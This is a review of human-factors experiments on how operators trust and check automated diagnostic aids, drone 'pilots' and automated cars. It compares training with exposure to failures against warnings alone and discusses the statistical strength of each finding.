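Several of these experiments use a simulated spacecraft life-support system, like the one Burkolter's students learned to run. When a part such as a valve breaks, an aid raises an alarm, names the cause and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator must record one reading every minute and click on a connection symbol whenever it appears.

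The aid can fail by not reporting a fault or by naming the wrong cause. An operator makes an omission error by overlooking a fault that the aid has missed, and a commission error by following a wrong recommendation.

### Training with missed faults

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared experiencing an aid's failures with only being warned about them. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, and on another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid missed two of the faults for half the students and made no mistakes for the rest.

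Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Met misses in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

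The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the effect is convincing even in such small groups. A warning alone had much less effect than two examples.

The students who had only been warned caught up after a single miss in the test. A change in perceived reliability does not easily explain this, because under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, someone who believed the aid was 95% reliable would still put it at about 86% after one error. More probably, these students learned that a silent failure really could happen and what one looked like. They may also still have been alert when the second miss came, only about 20 minutes after the first.

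The extra checking may not explain why the exposed group did better, since students who caught the first missed fault had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. To make sure that students noticed the misses during training, the researchers also had them record every fault and gave them feedback on their detection every 20 minutes. If only the exposed group did this, some of the benefit could have come from practice at spotting faults.

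Practising with an aid that missed faults did not make students more careful about its diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. The comparison is imprecise, because with 11 or 12 students per group, a difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. But by then the aid had also missed two faults during the test, and most students still followed its recommendation.

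A 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, did the reverse and exposed some students to wrong diagnoses in training. These students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did not check more often while the aid was silent. Each kind of failure therefore taught people to check the function that had failed. This resembles the split between compliance and reliance among people who worked with simple alarms, and an operator who judged the aid by a single overall reliability percentage would not behave this way. Bahner and colleagues advise trainers to include failures of every function the aid performs.

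### Following wrong advice after checking it

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment that shows more clearly whether getting a wrong diagnosis stops people from following the next one. In it, 88 engineering students used an updated version of the simulator. They practised manual diagnosis for about four hours and had to pass a 45-minute test on another day before they used the aid. The aid was always right during a short practice run.

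For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the test session was wrong. This failure is the one relevant to trainers, although it came after training had ended. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many accepted that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
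| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Reichenbach and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03 for the difference between the totals, but they used an approximation that is unreliable with so few errors. An exact test gives 0.049, which is weaker evidence. Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. Among those who had seen 20, which took about two hours, the error counts were 3 and 2. These are too few errors to establish that the benefit fades, but the result should worry a trainer who wants one demonstration to protect operators for months.

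The early failure had a longer-lasting effect on checking. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had experienced the failure opened 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no longer to decide. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, but never reached the other group's level.

Checking did not fall significantly in either of Reichenbach and colleagues' groups, and it did not fall over the first nine faults in Bahner and colleagues' experiment either. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected operators to become complacent gradually. In their account, correct advice builds trust, so operators check less, and because skipping a check usually does no harm, they go on to skip more. Trust did rise over the first three half-hour blocks among students who had seen no failure, but people in these sessions seem to have settled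 on a level of checking early and kept to it. Checking could still decline over weeks of work.

Checking did not always protect people from wrong advice. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading needed to reject it. When the researchers asked them afterwards, four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. In the earlier experiment, too, about one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the relevant readings. A trainer who counts the readings that operators open may therefore overestimate how well they are checking. To spot a wrong diagnosis, an operator has to compare readings and know which combination would contradict it.

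That may partly explain why far more students followed wrong advice in the 2008 experiment (74%) than in the 2010 one (20% or fewer). The 2010 students had to prove they could diagnose faults by hand, and they opened over 90% of the relevant readings, compared with 60% in 2008. The simulator and the aid had also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of manual skill. But it fits the earlier point that operators without feedback can judge an aid only as well as they can do the task themselves.

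### Three hours of training that left little trace

Failures in training do not always change later behaviour. In another process-control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with a system that was either 100% or 50% reliable. They then worked for two and a half hours with one that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Participants could choose among six levels of automation, and most chose a level that handled most tasks but left the decisions to them.

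The system's reliability during training had no strong effect on performance or complacency in the test. But people whose system was 60% reliable during the test performed worse and were less confident in themselves, and researchers saw complacency among those whose system was perfectly reliable.

This seems to contradict the Berlin results, but the test left little time for any benefit of training to appear. If a 60% reliable system fails at random, the chance that it gets its first three faults right is 0.6³, or 22%. Most people who trained with a perfect system and were tested with the 60% reliable one would therefore have met a failure within three faults, whereas Bahner and colleagues' students did not meet one until the tenth. In their experiment, one failure was enough to eliminate the difference between the groups. People tested with the perfect system never received wrong advice,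 so training could not protect them from following it.

A long test also gradually replaces the beliefs people formed in training, because under the delta rule each new outcome reduces the weight of the starting belief. Reichenbach and colleagues' sessions had five faults every half hour, so two and a half hours at that pace would give 25 outcomes. If training left two operators 50 points apart in their estimates of an aid's reliability, those outcomes would shrink the gap to 4 points at a learning rate of 0.1 and to 23 points at a rate of 0.03. Even at the faster rate, the average gap over the session would be nearly 20 points. The replacement of starting beliefs can therefore explain the missing effect only if people learned fairly fast, or if their choices did not depend much on their estimates. Averaging behaviour over a whole session also makes any effect of training on the first few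 decisions harder to detect.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect as well. If the 40 people were split evenly between the two kinds of training, the difference between the groups had to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Whether the type of training appears to matter also depends on what researchers measure. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (2000), Sauer, Hockey and Wastell trained 25 people on an earlier version of the life-support simulator. One group learned procedures for dealing with faults, and the other learned how the parts of the system affect one another. The type of training had little effect on how well people kept the system within limits, but considerable effects on how they managed it and on their mental models of it.

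Seventeen of the 25 returned eight months later without having practised in between. Their performance had not generally declined, although with complex faults they concentrated more on the main task at the expense of the others. This is encouraging about skills, but it does not show how long people remember an aid's failures, because the training covered faults in a simulator that ran largely by itself, not an adviser that might be wrong.

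### Complacency and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

The first part of that conclusion is a problem for single-task practice. Operators who practise with the aid alone may check it carefully because they have nothing else to do, and a trainer could mistake this for a habit that will continue on a busy shift. But the life-support experiments do not test this directly. All the students in the two Berlin experiments had the same two additional tasks during the test, so nobody knows how much they would have checked the aid without those tasks.

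Simple practice plausibly fails because an operator whose aid is nearly always right gets little evidence that checking is worthwhile, however long the practice lasts. There is better evidence for practice that includes failures. Two missed faults in training cut the share of students who overlooked the next one from 80% to 18%. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, meaning omission and commission errors. The result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion if it means that training has no effect on the bias. It is compatible with the weaker claim that training cannot eliminate the bias, since some exposed students still made both kinds of error.

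Another process-control experiment tested the two errors separately. After several trials of perfect advice, the aid suddenly disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. Both groups did worse, but wrong advice harmed accuracy much more than no advice did. People whose aid had disappeared mainly took longer. Wrong advice may be harder to cope with because it gives operators a plausible answer, whereas those with no aid know they have to find one themselves. This may also explain why the 2008 students did so much better with the second missed fault than with the wrong diagnosis.

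The standard for complacency in these experiments is strict. Bahner and colleagues gave a student a perfect score only for opening every reading that could help verify a diagnosis, however much effort that took. In the drone task, by contrast, each check harmed steering so much that the best policy was never to look. Opening a few readings in the life-support system takes little effort, and a wrong repair leaves the fault in place, so thorough checking was probably worthwhile there. But an operator who opens 60% of the readings on a different job could be making a sensible compromise.

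### Drone crews with an unreliable pilot

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared training that lowered people's expectations of a machine with training that improved how they worked with it. The experiment used 30 drone crews, each with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The two participants in each crew believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was an experimenter in another room following a script. The supposed program flew the aircraft rather than only giving advice.

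To photograph a target, the navigator had to tell the pilot about the route, the pilot and photographer had to agree on height, speed and camera settings, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good. Each session lasted about seven hours. It began with 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute training mission, which differed for three groups of ten teams:

- Control training taught the controls, roles and basic sequence of messages.
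- Coordination training also encouraged people to share information early. In the training mission, the pilot set an example by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
- Calibration training included a warning that the pilot was still in development and would make mistakes, and that people would have to be persistent with it. In the training mission, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told participants to send the message again because it might be malfunctioning.

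The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. Each mission after the first included two failures. Some were failures of the pilot, which misunderstood messages, applied the wrong speed and height or, in a simulated hijacking, headed for an enemy location while falsely reporting that it was on course. Others were equipment failures, such as a lost display.

Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than control teams did (p = 0.024). They also photographed targets more efficiently, but that test treats each team's many targets almost as if they came from separate teams, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Calibration training did not significantly improve either measure. Coordination training was meant to help teams cope with equipment failures, but the type of training made no difference to how well they did so.

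After the last mission, teams given calibration training agreed more with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other teams did. Their answers had stayed about the same since the first mission, which suggests that the failures surprised them less. But a longer questionnaire on the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no significant effect of the training.

Higher trust after a series of failures does not necessarily mean better calibration. Johnson and colleagues did not ask the teams to estimate how often the pilot performed correctly, so the teams' beliefs cannot be compared with the pilot's actual performance. The other teams' trust could have been closer to the pilot's true reliability.

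Even a team that judged the pilot's reliability perfectly would have had little use for that knowledge, because only the pilot could steer the aircraft. Participants could only keep trying to get their message across or give up on the target. This is a case where correcting a belief doesn't change which option is better. Coordination training taught people to respond to a failure by passing on the right information sooner, and they kept doing so after the pilot returned to its slower script.

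### The first takeover in an automated car

People who rent or buy an automated car may get even less training than the drone crews. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, tested introductions that a dealer or rental office might offer. They divided 84 people with little or no experience of such cars into four groups of 21. One group got no introduction, and the other three had a tour of about an hour covering the car's sensors, its limits and the moments when control passes between car and driver. One of these three groups watched the tour as text and video on a screen. The other two also practised in virtual reality, one with a game controller and one with a steering wheel and pedals.

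Everyone then completed three blocks in a driving simulator. While the car drove itself, they watched a nature series on a tablet. In each block, the car prompted them to take over twice, once because a vehicle was blocking the lane and once for a planned exit, both with ten seconds' notice. On another occasion, a prompt gave them the option of handing control back to the car.

| Introduction | Score on knowledge test | Time to take over at first blocked lane |
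|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.6 seconds |
| Video | 46% | 3.7 seconds |
| Virtual reality, game controller | 63% | 2.9 seconds |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.8 seconds |

By the second blocked lane, the differences in takeover time were no longer significant. Drivers with no introduction had learned from one real takeover request roughly what the others had learned in an hour. People who had practised with a wheel and pedals held a steadier lane position after the first takeover, but this advantage disappeared after the second.

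Some of the early advantage may come from having practised the movements and knowing where the button was, rather than from a better mental model. The video group, which learned about the same situations without practising them, was slower than the two virtual reality groups. The practical size of the benefit is also uncertain. On average, even the untrained drivers took control with more than five seconds to spare, and the type of introduction had no significant overall effect on how close drivers came to a collision.

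Trust rose with experience from about 4 to just over 5 on the questionnaire's scale among people who had received no introduction or only the video, and stayed steady in the virtual reality groups. By the end, trust did not differ between the groups. The car issued every takeover request correctly and in good time, although Ebnali and colleagues describe these requests as failures. Drivers therefore had good reason to trust its warnings more after each block. They learned nothing about a car that fails to detect an obstacle and gives no warning. Most students in the life-support simulator overlooked this kind of failure when they had only been warned about it.

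### Figures, failure types and habits

The experiments used similar names for different kinds of training. The next table groups them by what people could have learned from the training or, in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, from the early failure.

| Experience | What it could teach | Where it made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | That the aid can miss faults, and how to spot them | Checking during silences and the first missed fault |
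| One wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | That a diagnosis can be wrong | Checking diagnoses and, less certainly, following wrong ones |
| Early exchange of information (Johnson and colleagues) | A habit of working with the machine | Overcoming the pilot's failures |
| Warnings and a slow pilot (Johnson and colleagues) | That the machine will fail | One rating of trust |
| Tours of an automated car (Ebnali and colleagues) | The car's limits and how to take over | The first takeover |

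None of this training gave people a figure for the aid's reliability. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid missed 20% of faults in the exposed group's training but none of the first nine in the test, so students who expected the same rate in the test would have been wrong. The misses still helped them, which supports adding failures to practice when the aim is to teach operators what a failure looks like. Operators would need another source for how often to expect one.

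These experiments also do not settle whether people should practise with one task or two, because none compared groups with and without other work during practice. Their groups differed in the failures they met, the information they received or the equipment they used. Reichenbach and colleagues' students, who checked most, had learned to diagnose faults themselves before they used the aid. That supports practising the aided task until operators can do it without help, but it does not show whether they should practise with the aid as their only task.

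Practising with missed faults and touring the car both helped most clearly at the first failure, and the comparison groups caught up once they had experienced a failure themselves. A first failure does little harm in a laboratory, but in a plant or on a road it may cause an accident, so an advantage that lasts for a single event can still justify the training.

It would have to last until that event, though. In Bahner and colleagues' test, the first missed fault came about 70 minutes after the start. If an aid misses one fault in 200 and an operator deals with ten faults a day, the first miss will come after 20 working days on average, and many operators will wait much longer. By then they will have seen a long run of correct alarms. A trainer could insert a simulated failure from time to time rather than only demonstrating one at the start, but these experiments do not show how often this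 would be needed.
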